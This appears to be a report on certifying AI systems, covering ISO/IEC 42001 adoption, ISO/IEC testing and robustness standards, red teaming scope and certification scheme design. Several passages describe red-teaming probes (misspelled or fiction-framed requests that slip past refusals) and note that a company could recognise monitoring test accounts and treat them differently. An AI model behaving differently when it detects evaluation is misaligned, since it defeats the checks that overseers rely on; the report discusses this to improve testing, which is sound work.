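Certification bodies must upload the management system certificates they issue to a worldwide database, where customers can check whether a certificate is genuine. More than 65,000 users had opened accounts by January 2025 (IAF, 2025). That figure reflects interest in certificates of every kind, so it doesn't measure adoption of ISO/IEC 42001, which was then barely a year old. Announcements by individual companies and certifiers are a better guide to how the AI standard has spread.

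The number of accredited certifiers has grown. ANAB, a US accreditation body, recognised Schellman in 2024 as its first certification body for the standard. BSI (2026) announced in March 2026 that ANAB and the British and Dutch accreditation bodies had accredited it. An Italian body has accredited another large certifier, according to Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026).

AWS announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024. The certificate covers Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. Bedrock gives customers access to models from several developers, and the certificate covers how AWS runs the service, not how those developers trained their models. AI Governance Handbook credits Anthropic with the first certificate of this kind, in January 2025, but AWS announced its certificate two months earlier.

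IBM's certificate covers the management system for its Granite language models. Gauthier and Leist, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, report that Schellman finished the process in under three months and found no nonconformities. They also quote an IBM vice president who calls Granite the first open model family "to meet that bar". But the standard's requirements apply to management systems, so a model can't meet them. Gauthier and Leist say that IBM goes beyond the certification requirements when it stress-tests Granite against real-world threats.

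Other holders mainly use AI or advise clients about it. AI Governance Handbook lists Changi Airport in Singapore and the automation company UiPath. KPMG (2025) announced that its international entity had been certified, after its member firms in Australia, Spain, India and the United States, and presented the certificate as a sign of global leadership in trustworthy AI. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can't establish leadership, because the standard doesn't rank organisations.

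AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings. Clean results like AWS's and IBM's may reflect careful preparation, but they are hard to interpret because companies have little reason to announce an audit that went badly.

### Do certified organisations do better?

ISO/IEC 42001 is probably too new for a good study of its effects. AWS won't finish its first three-year certification cycle until November 2027. The evidence on older management system standards is mildly encouraging.

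Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, comparing those that had adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that had not. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the companies that survived, adopters also had faster growth in sales, employment and pay. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs didn't. Injuries are the more relevant outcome for AI safety, because a certificate can win a company new customers even if the company hasn't changed how it operates.

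ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, is a closer parallel because pollution mostly harms people outside the company. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 US industrial facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations.

Both studies have to account for self-selection. Companies choose whether to seek a certificate, and well-run companies may be more likely to want one. They would then do better than others even if certification had no effect. Levine and Toffel tried to solve this by matching adopters with similar companies, and Potoski and Prakash by modelling which facilities would join. Such methods can adjust for differences that appear in the data, such as size and industry. They are much less reliable for differences that don't, such as a new director who cares about safety,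 gets the company certified and would have made it safer anyway.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that avoided the problem in pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally chose and paid their own auditors. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the legal limit, and the plants they audited went on to pollute less.

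The Gujarat auditors were measuring emissions, not assessing management systems, and the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the payment alone mattered. But companies that want ISO/IEC 42001 certificates also choose and pay their certifiers, which creates a conflict of interest. The ban on consulting removes a different conflict. Accreditation is a partial safeguard, as is the requirement that certifiers show that financial pressure doesn't compromise their impartiality. Neither is as strong as taking the choice of auditor away from the client.

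A similar study of AI would also need an outcome to measure. The American research used injury claims and compliance records, which existed for both certified and uncertified companies. There is no equally complete record of AI incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers build a shared incident database and that governments make companies disclose severe incidents. With these, researchers could at least compare certified and uncertified developers. Until then, the claim that ISO/IEC 42001 certification makes AI safer is plausible but untested.

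### Good processes and bad models

Even if certification improves companies on average, it gives little direct evidence about any particular model. Surve and colleagues point out that an audit of the management system doesn't validate the safety or security of the AI system it governs. A developer could follow every procedure and still release a chatbot with a dangerous flaw that its tests were too weak to find.

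A pass can also hide large differences in how well a company carries out its practices. Surve and colleagues invented a company with a fleet of autonomous vehicles and scored each of its practices for maturity, which includes how consistently the company performs, monitors and improves the practice. About 90% of the audit entries conformed to ISO/IEC 42001, but only 34% of the conforming entries met the researchers' definition of high assurance. Under other definitions, the share ranged from 22% to 46%. Because the company was fictional, these percentages don't indicate how real companies would score, but they show how a conforming practice could still be too immature for the risks involved.

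The best argument for certifying processes is that tests of a model miss a lot too. Surve and colleagues also applied their method to an accident in October 2023, in which another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then pulled over with the pedestrian still underneath it. Its software had lost track of where the pedestrian was, and remote staff could not step in before the manoeuvre ended. Investigators also found deficiencies in how the company communicated and reported the incident. A good test of the driving software might have revealed the faulty manoeuvre, but not the weak reporting process, which only an examination of the company could have found. The accident happened two months before ISO/IEC 42001 came out, so it isn't evidence of whether certification works.

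Processes also last longer than models. A rule requiring a refusal test before each release can cover every later version of a chatbot. An auditor can check whether the developer follows that rule even while experts disagree about the best test. This is a large part of why ISO could publish a management system standard for AI in 2023, before there was an agreed way to test most of the properties people worry about.

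Insurers have reasons to want both kinds of evidence. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and colleagues advise insurers to ask about a client's governance and to conduct or require performance evaluations and red teaming, in which experts try to make the system misbehave. They also call for prescriptive standards for AI agents, modeled on the electrical safety standards of Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894.

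ISO and IEC allow for a similar combination. According to the introduction to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), a scheme for certifying AI products can use a developer's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid duplicate checks. The product certifier would then have less to audit at the company but would still need a method for testing the product.

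## What has been standardized for testing and verifying AI systems?

A certification body that wants to test an AI product, as well as audit its developer, can already use several ISO and IEC documents. SC 42 has published an overview of AI testing, a method for proving that a neural network is robust, and documents on measuring accuracy and quality. It is also drafting documents on red teaming and generative AI. Nearly all of these documents cover how to plan a test, take measurements and report the results, so someone else has to decide what result is good enough.

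### Planning the tests

The broadest of these documents is ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (2025), Part 2 of *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI*. It adapts ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, a general series on software testing, to AI. Testers must follow the test processes in that series and keep the records it prescribes.

Suppose a laboratory applies the document to the hypothetical chatbot that must refuse to help with explosives. The testers first list what could go wrong in the development process, data, model, inputs, and outputs. They estimate how likely and severe each problem is, rank them, and choose tests for those that testing can address.

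Testers can design such a test by equivalence partitioning, which means dividing the possible inputs into groups that the system ought to treat alike and taking examples from each. With 20 languages and three kinds of request (plain, misspelled and disguised as fiction), the chatbot's inputs form 60 groups. If the testers try requests from 45 of them, their coverage is 75%. They could reach 100% with one request per group, but 60 requests are weak evidence, because a chatbot that refuses only 97% of the time would refuse all 60 about 16% of the time.

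Software testers usually work upwards from single pieces of code to the complete system. For AI, ISO/IEC add two levels near the bottom, data quality testing and model testing. Data quality testing might reveal that nearly all of a chatbot's training examples of refusals are in English. Model testing could measure how often the model refuses requests before the developer adds filters. ISO/IEC call it essential to repeat the model tests periodically once the system is in use.

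An assessor could check whether a laboratory had met the requirements of ISO/IEC TS 42119-2. But the requirements cover how testing is done, so labeling a product "tested in accordance with ISO/IEC TS 42119-2" would not mean that it had done well in the tests.

The document also does not require a company to test for every risk. ISO/IEC note that the best treatment is sometimes to accept a risk, transfer it to someone else or prepare a contingency plan. This makes sense for a developer with a limited budget. A certification scheme would have to restrict these choices, because otherwise a company could accept the risk that its system gives bomb-making advice and skip the test.

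### Proof, simulation and evaluation

Part 3 of the series covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation. The first final draft went back to the committee in 2025, and ISO/IEC registered a second for approval in February 2026. The 2025 draft is guidance and does not prescribe one approach for all AI systems.

For formal methods, ISO/IEC distinguish soundness from completeness. A verification process is sound if every property it reports actually holds, and complete if it reports every property that holds. Soundness matters most to a certifier, because an unsound process could approve a dangerous system. Incompleteness is more of a problem for the developer, because an incomplete process may fail to verify a good system.

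When a solver can neither prove nor disprove a property, ISO/IEC suggest in the draft strengthening the condition on the inputs, the condition on the outputs, or both. With a stronger condition on the inputs, the proof covers fewer of them. This is reasonable during development, but in certification it would let a developer keep narrowing the range of inputs until the solver could prove the property. A certification scheme would therefore have to fix that range before anyone ran the solver.

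The draft discusses simulation mainly for machines that act in the physical world, such as driverless cars and surgical robots. Simulation is safer than early trials on real roads, gives developers faster feedback, and lets them stage rare events. But the world being simulated can change. Developers have tested driverless cars mostly among human drivers, and as more cars drive themselves, it becomes harder to know in advance what the correct test result is.

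Evaluation includes benchmarking, assessments of how well people can understand a system's output, and measures of calibration. A well-calibrated model that reports 90% confidence is right about 90% of the time. Suppose an image classifier reports 90% confidence on 200 pictures and gets 75% of them right, a gap of 15 percentage points. On another 800 pictures it reports 60% confidence and gets 58% right, a gap of two points. Its expected calibration error, the average gap weighted by the number of pictures, is 4.6 points. Its maximum calibration error, the largest gap, is 15 points. Both measures appear in the draft, so a buyer's requirement of "a calibration error below 5" is ambiguous unless it names one of them.

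### Red teaming and generative AI

Part 7 will give guidance on red teaming for all types of AI system. Its scope, which ISO/IEC registered in April 2025, covers identifying risks and routes of attack, planning and carrying out the exercise, and reporting the findings. In August 2026 the German standards body's project page still listed it as ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7. AWI means "approved work item", an early stage.

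Singapore proposed Part 8, the part most relevant to chatbots. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that SC 42 considered the project at its April 2026 plenary, and that Singapore's authorities call it the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI. In mid-2026, Part 8 was still an approved work item, though ISO/IEC recorded that a working group had prepared a draft. Unlike Part 7, it is meant to contain requirements as well as guidance.

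In the proposal, which the British standards body put out for comment, the sponsors say they want a standard because developers, government institutes and academics test generative AI in inconsistent ways, which makes their results hard to compare. The ISO/IEC standard would combine red teaming with benchmarking, which scores a system against a target set in advance. Safety counts as part of quality for this purpose.

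Part 8 covers only systems that take text and return text, so a chatbot that draws pictures or talks aloud would be partly outside its scope. Its red teaming covers only attacks that use prompts. It leaves out data poisoning, where an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data, and model inversion, where an attacker reconstructs private training data from a model's outputs.

More surprisingly, the sponsors plan to describe what an assessment should cover only qualitatively, without specifying quantities such as a minimum number of prompts. This is hard to reconcile with their aim of comparable results. Suppose one laboratory tries 50 randomly chosen prompts, another tries 5,000, and neither sees a failure. The first can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 5.8%, while the second can say it is below about 0.06%. Both laboratories could meet the requirements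 of the final text if it follows the proposal.

One reason to leave the numbers out is that a homework helper and a medical adviser need different amounts of testing. Another is that laboratories might meet a fixed number with 1,000 nearly identical prompts. Even so, Part 8 could require a laboratory to report the uncertainty of its result, which would show the difference between testing with 50 prompts and 5,000 without requiring either number.

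SC 42 is preparing a related document, ISO/IEC 25590, on measuring the quality of the output data of generative AI applications. It had reached the committee draft stage by mid-2026, and ISO/IEC describe its scope, too, as guidance.

### A robustness check in numbers

The most exact published methods concern robustness, a system's ability to keep performing well when conditions vary. Part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029 is a 2021 Technical Report that surveys methods for neural networks. Part 2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is a full International Standard on formal methods.

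Part 2 covers four properties. Stability means the output stays the same when the input changes, and sensitivity is how much the output changes. Relevance is which inputs most affect the result, such as whether a network recognises a car by its wheels or by the road beneath it. Reachability is whether a system acting over many steps can end up in a particular state.

A user who wants to check stability must define at least the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the property that should hold. The following toy example shows what that involves. A small network decides whether a machine may keep running. It receives the motor speed, x₁, and the coolant flow, x₂, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and computes

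h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

score = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

The machine runs if the score is positive and stops otherwise. At a speed of 0.6 and a coolant flow of 0.4, h₁ is 1.0, h₂ is 0.2 and the score is 0.3, so the machine runs.

The sensors are imprecise, and the user wants the decision to stay the same if each reading is off by up to 0.1. The inputs are then all combinations of a speed from 0.5 to 0.7 and a flow from 0.3 to 0.5. The possible outputs are "run" and "stop", and the property is that the output is always "run".

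A quick way to check this is to follow the ranges through the network, which is a simple form of abstract interpretation. Over these inputs, h₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and h₂ lies between 0 and 0.4. The lowest score consistent with those ranges is 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. Since that is negative, the check hasn't proved the property. It hasn't found a failure either, because h₁ reaches 0.8 only at the lowest speed and h₂ reaches 0.4 only at the highest, so no single speed produces both values.

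An exact method keeps track of that connection. The speed is never below the coolant flow in this range, so the score simplifies to (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.5, or 2x₂ − 0.5. The score is smallest at the lowest flow, 0.3, where it equals 0.1. It is therefore positive everywhere in the range, which proves the property.

If the user allows errors of 0.2 instead, a speed of 0.6 with a flow of 0.2 is a counterexample, because the score is −0.1 and the machine stops. ISO/IEC also allow a search for the largest range over which the output is stable. In this example, the output is stable for any error below 0.15.

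The same network at the same reading can yield a proof, an inconclusive result or a counterexample, depending on the size of the sensor error and whether the exact method is used. The standard leaves both choices to the user, so two users who picked errors of 0.1 and 0.2 could both follow it and reach opposite verdicts.

To be compared under the standard, two networks must perform the same task, and their proofs must cover the same inputs and objective. A rival manufacturer with a proof for errors of up to 0.18 would have the better network only if its proof started from the same reading.

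A proof of this kind holds only near its starting point. At a coolant flow of 0.3, the network also lets the machine run, but an error of 0.1 would change its decision. Any network that sometimes outputs "run" and sometimes "stop" has readings close to the point where it switches, so a certifier can't require stability everywhere. The certifier would have to specify which readings to check and what share of them must be stable, and ISO/IEC 24029-2 leaves both choices to the user.

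A global property covers all possible inputs. For this network, a useful one is that the machine never runs when the coolant flow is below 0.2. If the speed is at least as high as the flow, the score is 2x₂ − 0.5, which is below −0.1. If the speed is lower than the flow, h₂ is zero and the score is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is less than 2x₂ − 0.5 and so also below −0.1. The property therefore holds for every input, and it would probably interest a safety engineer more than any of the local results. Such properties are easy to write when the inputs are speeds and flows, but much harder when they are the individual pixels of a photograph, which mean little on their own.

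### Robustness from samples

Most networks that people want to certify are far too large for this treatment. Part 3 of ISO/IEC 24029 will therefore cover statistical methods, which test a sample of inputs. National bodies finished voting on the enquiry draft, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, in April 2026, according to Serbia's standards institute.

ISO/IEC come closest to setting a pass mark in this draft. Users must set a threshold before the assessment and justify it in their documentation. If the measured failure rate is below the threshold, they must consider the system robust for the property being assessed.

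In the machine monitor example, suppose sensor errors can be up to 0.2. If testers draw readings evenly from that range, the network wrongly outputs "stop" whenever the coolant flow is below 0.25, which is one-eighth of the time. The network is therefore robust at a threshold of 15% but not at 10%. For errors of up to 0.16, only about 3% of readings fail. A tester who tried 20 random readings would then have a 53% chance of seeing no failures, although the exact method would find one.

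Setting the failure-rate threshold beforehand stops a developer from moving it after seeing the result, but the developer can still set it too high. The draft requires users to consider the task, the context and good practice, and a certifier could object to a weak justification, but good practice for many AI systems is unsettled. The rule also compares the measured failure rate with the threshold without adding a margin for sampling error, so 9 failures in 100 trials would meet a 10% threshold even though the true rate could easily be 12%.

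The second main approach in the draft compares performance under normal and unusual conditions. One example is a speech recogniser designed for the German spoken in Germany but used by Austrians. Suppose it gets 95% of words right for Germans and 90% for Austrians, a drop of five points, while a rival gets 70% and 67%, a drop of three. If the largest drop allowed is four points, only the rival counts as robust, although the first product is more accurate for both groups. A scheme that used this measure would also need to set a minimum level of performance.

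Some of these methods would work well for testing chatbots. Testers can swap neighbouring letters in a request, or add a random web address to it, and see whether the answer changes. A chatbot fails if it refuses a request for a bomb recipe but complies when the same request contains a typing error. Testers can detect this failure without writing a correct answer to compare against.

The draft is also stricter than many AI documents about what happens after release. Users must regularly collect data from actual use and check the system against the original thresholds, more often if the risks are high. If the network keeps learning, they must test the updated version on both the old and new data. ISO/IEC warn that two families of methods in the draft, one based on how well the data separate and the other on the curvature of the network's output, should be used only to compare models because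 they can't show that any one model is robust enough.

### Accuracy and quality

Many AI systems classify things, and judging them by the share of answers they get right can be very misleading. If 10 of 1,000 scans show a tumour, a program that labels every scan healthy is 99% accurate but finds no tumours. People who want to compare classifiers therefore have to agree on what to measure and how.

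ISO/IEC TS 4213, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), specifies methods for measuring how well machine learning models classify data. ISO and IEC confirmed it in 2025 and are preparing a full International Standard to replace it. The new version, registered as an enquiry draft in May 2026, also covers regression (predicting a number, such as a house price), clustering and recommendation, according to ISO/IEC. Its scope is still performance measurement, so a hospital or regulator would have to decide how many tumours a program may miss.

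ISO/IEC 25059, from 2023, is a quality model, an organised list of the characteristics that make a system good. It belongs to the SQuaRE family of software quality standards. Eight of its characteristics, such as reliability and security, describe the product itself, and five, such as freedom from risk, describe the product in use. Robustness comes under reliability. According to ISO/IEC's *Software engineering*, users can compare their stated requirements with the list to find gaps. That would help the owner of a certification scheme notice, for example, that it covers accuracy but not whether operators can intervene.

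The companion guide is TS 25058, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering — Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation (SQuaRE)* (2024). It suggests ways to evaluate each characteristic, including expert panels, field trials and comparison with similar systems. For robustness, it recommends that organisations test rare and abnormal events, look for the system's breaking points, and then decide whether the system is robust enough.

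ISO/IEC explain in the introduction that they give no exact measurements or thresholds because these vary with the nature of each system. This is a fair reason to leave thresholds out of a guide that covers everything from spam filters to surgical robots, but a less convincing reason to leave them out of every narrower standard. The drafting rules allow a committee to include a pass mark, so a standard for one use, such as reading chest X-rays, could have one.

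Both quality documents are likely to change. ISO and IEC have marked TS 25058 for revision, and an SC 42 meeting agenda on the Bureau of Indian Standards website lists ISO/IEC 25059 among active projects.

### What a certifier could use now

The table gives the latest recorded status of each document.

| Document | Type | Status | Requirements or guidance | Pass threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42119-2, overview of AI testing | Technical Specification | Published November 2025 | Requirements on process and records, plus guidance | None apparent |
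| 42119-3, verification and validation analysis | Technical Specification | Second final draft, February 2026 | Guidance | None apparent |
| 42119-7, red teaming | Technical Specification | Approved project, August 2026 | Guidance | None in the scope |
| 42119-8, text-based generative AI | Technical Specification | Approved project, mid-2026 | Requirements and guidance planned | None planned |
| 24029-1, overview of robustness | Technical Report | Published 2021 | Information only | None |
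| 24029-2, formal methods for robustness | International Standard | Published 2023 | Requirements on stating what to prove, plus guidance | User states the property |
| 24029-3, statistical methods for robustness | International Standard | Enquiry vote closed April 2026 | Requirements and guidance | User must set and justify one |
| TS 4213, classification performance | Technical Specification | Published 2022, replacement in draft | Measurement methods | None in the scope |
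| 25059, quality model | International Standard | Published 2023, apparently under revision | List of characteristics | None apparent |
| TS 25058, quality evaluation | Technical Specification | Published 2024, due for revision | Guidance | Deliberately omitted |

Of the published documents, 42119-2 and 24029-2 are the most useful to a certifier because they contain requirements that an assessor can check. A scheme owner could require a laboratory to plan and record its tests under 42119-2 and to prove a stated property under 24029-2. The owner would still have to specify the property, the range of inputs and the pass mark.

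That division of labour is normal. A standard for measuring noise needn't set a limit on how loud a lawnmower may be. For AI, however, much of the measurement method is also left unspecified. Two laboratories that use the same noise standard will place the microphone at the same distance, but two that use 42119-2 can choose different prompts, different numbers of prompts and different ways to grade the answers. A scheme owner who wants comparable certificates has to specify those details too, which is most of the work of designing a test.

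### General-purpose models and agents

Several of the documents apply to any AI system, including the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, but they are better suited to a single-purpose system such as a tumour detector. Model testing under 42119-2 checks whether a model performs acceptably in its intended context of use, and a general-purpose model has thousands of such contexts. The developer can test a sample of them, but the document gives no rule for deciding when the sample is large enough.

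ISO/IEC 24029-2 has a similar problem with the range of inputs. It suggests that users can describe a range of texts by, for example, maximum sentence length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of 20 words. A proof doesn't have to try each string, but it needs a mathematical description of the network. Modern language models are transformers, and the standard calls their self-attention layers the most challenging part to verify. It describes a method for transformers. It also states that most current neural networks are piecewise linear, a type that is easier to verify, but this is a poor description of the systems that worry regulators today.

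None of the documents specifically covers agents built on language models, which carry out tasks over many steps by using other software. The closest concept in 24029-2 is reachability. A company with an agent that handles refunds could define "the same customer has received the same refund twice" as a state the agent must never reach. To prove that the agent never reaches it, the company would need a model of how the payment system responds to each of the agent's actions. Such a model might be feasible for one payment system, but nobody has one for an agent that can browse the whole internet.

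Sampling doesn't easily avoid this problem. If an agent can choose among 10 actions at each of 30 steps, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences, and a billion tests would cover one in 10²¹ of them. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 acknowledges that statistical tests can miss the sequences that lead to a bad state. It recommends statistical testing only when the range of outputs is small enough and the tests cover enough sequences, and many of the agents that companies now sell don't meet those conditions.

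TS 25058 gives more practical advice on the narrower question of whether people can control a system. It recommends that evaluators test each control function, measure how long it takes to work, and check whether it still works when something else has gone wrong. For the refund agent, evaluators could press the stop button during a payment and count how many more refunds go out. The company would have to decide how many are acceptable.

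## How could an AI system, rather than a company, be certified?

Product certification would apply to the refund agent rather than the company that sells it. The owner of the certification scheme would take over from the company in setting the limit on unwanted refunds. A laboratory would test the agent, and a certification body would decide whether it had met the limit.

### What a scheme has to contain

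ISO/IEC 17067 is the general guide to designing certification schemes. ISO/IEC's *Fundamentals of and guidelines for conformity assessment schemes* (2025) is the enquiry draft of a new edition, which extends the guide from product certification to conformity assessment in general. ISO/IEC's term for the thing someone wants certified is the "object".

For the hypothetical chatbot that must refuse to help with explosives, the object might be release 4.1, including its filters and its system prompt, the hidden instructions that the company gives the model. ISO/IEC recommend that requirements state results, with limits and tolerances, in words that different certification bodies will apply in the same way. "Refuses at least 99% of the test requests" follows that advice. The draft also allows general requirements such as "safe to use", which would leave each certification body to decide what safety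 means for a chatbot.

A published ISO test would supply only part of the scheme, because the scheme's owner must also write rules for reviewing the results and dealing with failures. If those rules are loose, two certification bodies can follow the same scheme and give quite different levels of assurance. Very detailed rules avoid this, but the scheme then covers fewer products and is slower to improve.

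The laboratory would work under ISO/IEC 17025, which sets requirements for its competence, impartiality and consistent operation. The certification scheme specifies which tests to use. If the scheme includes a decision rule, the laboratory can report a pass or a fail, but only for the items it tested. The certification body, working under ISO/IEC 17065, checks that the laboratory tested the correct object and applied the correct requirements. Its certificate can cover the whole object.

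A laboratory can test a few toasters and issue a certificate that covers the others from the same production line. Copies of a chatbot are normally identical, so testing more of them would be pointless, and most of the uncertainty comes from conversations nobody tested. But a company might run a cheaper, compressed version of the model at busy times, and the certification scheme would have to forbid this or test that version too.

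A scheme owner can also repeat or recheck some of the assessments, without revealing in advance which ones, to keep certification bodies and laboratories careful. This is similar to the rechecking of readings in the Gujarat pollution experiment. It costs extra, so ISO/IEC suggest concentrating on the activities where attention to detail matters most.

### Checks after the certificate

ISO/IEC 17067 sorts product certification schemes into types, mainly by what happens after the certificate is issued. The chatbot examples in the table are illustrative.

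| Type | Later checks | What this could mean for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | None; the certificate covers the type examined | One test of release 4.1 |
| 1b | None; the certificate covers one batch | Little use, since copies are identical |
| 2 | Samples from the market | Testers open ordinary customer accounts |
| 3 | Samples from the factory, and the production process | Testers try new releases before launch and examine how the company prepares them |
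| 4 | Samples from the factory, the market or both, and the production process | Either or both kinds of test, and the same examination |
| 5 | As type 4, with a management system audit as an alternative or addition to the process check | The same tests, with an audit of the company's AI management system |
| 6 | For services and processes: management system audits and checks of the service or process | Regular audits and tests of the chatbot as an online service |

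Market sampling has two drawbacks for physical goods. It can take a lot of resources, and customers already have the product by the time testers find a serious fault. Both drawbacks are smaller for a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers, because a tester needs only an account and the company can correct the fault for everyone at once. The drawbacks remain for a model whose weights anyone can download, since the company can't recall the copies.

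ISO/IEC also allow continuous surveillance through automated monitoring. A laboratory could send the chatbot 50 test requests a day, or 350 a week. If the refusal rate fell from 99.5% to 97%, expected failures would rise from about two a week to about ten. An annual audit could miss that drop for months. But the company shouldn't be able to recognise the test accounts, or it could treat them differently from other accounts.

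### Certifying the system or checking a claim

Some facts about an AI system are hard to test from outside. For example, a company may claim that it didn't train its chatbot on customers' private messages, but no number of conversations with the chatbot could establish that. A body working under ISO/IEC 17029 could examine the training records and confirm the claim, though it would be assessing that claim rather than the chatbot itself.

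ISO/IEC 17029 therefore fits best beside product certification, as a source of evidence about things that have already happened. ISO/IEC allow a separate scheme to use verification results in its certification decisions. They give the example of a programme that certifies renewable energy processes and also verifies claims about carbon emissions each year. An AI scheme could similarly test the refusal rate and verify each year how the company used its customers' data.

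A developer could also have its test results verified and advertise them without seeking a product certificate. That would be cheaper, but the developer would choose which claim to make. It could report its refusal rate in English and omit the rates for the other 19 languages.

### A framework for AI schemes

In June 2024, the American National Standards Institute proposed what became ISO/IEC 42007. The proposal form, ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), lists a Microsoft employee as the proposer's contact and an employee of DAkkS, Germany's accreditation body, as project leader. The proposers argued that certification to ISO/IEC 42001 was already under way, so the next task was to certify AI systems themselves, and that no international guidance explained how to do this for intangible products. They planned to build on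 the general guidance for product certification, including types 5 and 6.

The 2024 draft that accompanied the form advises scheme owners to specify the AI system's objectives, intended use, inputs and outputs, and the life cycle stages the scheme covers. They should also choose which properties to assess. ISO/IEC list 25 candidates, including accuracy, truthfulness, controllability and trustworthiness. An annex has a table for each property's description, usual controls, assessment methods and relevant standards, but only the property names are filled in.

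The drafters didn't expect any scheme to cover all 25 properties. Their sensible rule for shortening the list was that the guide should probably leave out any property that nobody could turn into a requirement an assessor could check. Accuracy would stay on the list for many systems, but "trustworthiness" would probably have to be split into several narrower requirements first.

They disagreed more seriously about "joint certification", which combines a product certificate with ISO/IEC 42001. Supporters thought certifying both the system and the organisation gave the strongest assurance. Others replied that product schemes had included management audits for years and didn't need a new label. A third group objected to relying on management systems at all, because an organisation sets its own objectives and assesses its own risks, so it may aim lower than other people would accept.

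The last objection is a good reason not to let an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate replace a product test, but a weaker reason to leave out the audit. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards bodies, describes how the EU has assessed medical software. Under the old rules, assessors expected manufacturers of software devices to have their whole quality system assessed, on the grounds that nobody can test software exhaustively. The current rules no longer require this, but CEN-CENELEC knew of no software manufacturer that had chosen a route based on checking the product or its production instead. A chatbot scheme could likewise add an audit to the refusal test, for example to check how the company handles reports of dangerous answers.

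Under another annex, a laboratory or certification body could demonstrate its competence through accreditation, peer assessment or self-declaration. A scheme owner who wants strangers to trust the certificates has good reason to rule out self-declaration. The draft's model certificate can identify the exact AI system, the dated requirements, the expiry date, the system's intended users and uses, and any uses it isn't intended for. A buyer could then see that a certificate for a customer-service chatbot doesn't cover medical advice.

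The joint working group of SC 42 and CASCO has since taken the project to the enquiry stage. The 24-page enquiry draft, ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2026), still covers guidance on developing and operating schemes for every kind of AI system. A scheme owner who follows it would have to find or write the tests and pass marks separately.

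### Describing what the certificate covers

SC 42 has a separate proposal for a standard on what to include in a description of the AI system under assessment. The proposal, *Framework for describing AI systems as object of conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 26741), states that ISO/IEC 42007 does not define how to describe the system, and that certification bodies now use different structures, terms and levels of detail, which makes their results hard to compare.

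Whether an AI system passes can depend on which components are tested. One laboratory might test a chatbot's model with its system prompt and measure a 96% refusal rate. Another might also include the filter that blocks dangerous replies and measure 99.5%. Both results could be correct, but if the threshold is 99%, only the system with the filter passes. If a certificate names only "Acme Assistant 4.1", a buyer can't tell whether the test included the filter.

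The proposed standard would require a system's description to include a minimum set of elements, with others optional. The elements would include the system's boundaries, its intended purpose and the setting in which it operates. Developers, customers and independent certifiers could use the same format. Unlike ISO/IEC 42007, the document would contain requirements, so an assessor could reject an incomplete description. Voting on the proposal closed on 16 July 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

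Even with a complete description, the scheme owner would still have to decide how much of the system may change before the certificate lapses, because the document would not define assessment procedures. A precise description would at least make changes easier to spot.

### A new model, a new prompt and a new tool

The chatbot company gets a certificate for release 4.1 in January. In March it keeps the name and logo customers see but switches to an updated model, rewrites the system prompt to make the chatbot friendlier, and adds a web search tool.

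If the certificate covers only the model, it doesn't apply to the new model, and it never covered the prompt or the tool. If it covers the complete chatbot, each of the three changes alters what was certified. A type 6 certificate for the online service could remain valid through the changes if the regular audits and tests went well, but a customer in March would learn little from it about the new version.

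The answer is clearest under Type 1a, where the certificate covers the type tested in January. The certification body may let the manufacturer use that certificate as a basis for declaring that later items conform. This works for toasters because later ones are meant to be the same as the one tested. An updated AI model is a different product, so the declaration would again be the company's own claim.

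ISO/IEC suggest that a certification scheme's rules state how much the certified object can change before it must be assessed again, but they don't propose a limit. ISO/IEC 17065 has a clause on changes that affect certification. Any scheme that uses the standard should be compatible with that clause, but it still has to define which changes matter for AI.

The 2024 draft of ISO/IEC 42007 has a note under its heading for updates that begins "Not sure how to tackle this." One option was for the guide just to tell scheme owners to have some rule for updates. Another was to let a certificate stay valid indefinitely unless the system's properties got worse. The second option would work only if somebody kept testing, because the company and its customers might not notice that the refusal rate had fallen from 99% to 96%.

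A scheme could treat the three changes separately. A new model should normally trigger the full refusal test, even if the supplier calls the update minor, because an update meant to improve the chatbot's French could also change how it responds to disguised requests for explosives. If the chatbot company rents its model from another developer, the scheme should also require a contract under which that developer announces changes in advance. Otherwise the certified chatbot could change without its seller knowing.

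System prompts are harder because the length of an edit doesn't reliably predict its effect. Replacing a paragraph about opening hours is probably harmless, while adding "never disappoint a customer" might weaken refusals. A scheme could exempt edits to a fixed list of facts, such as prices and addresses, and require a short automated test after any other edit. The rule of 299 requests without a failure would suit this test.

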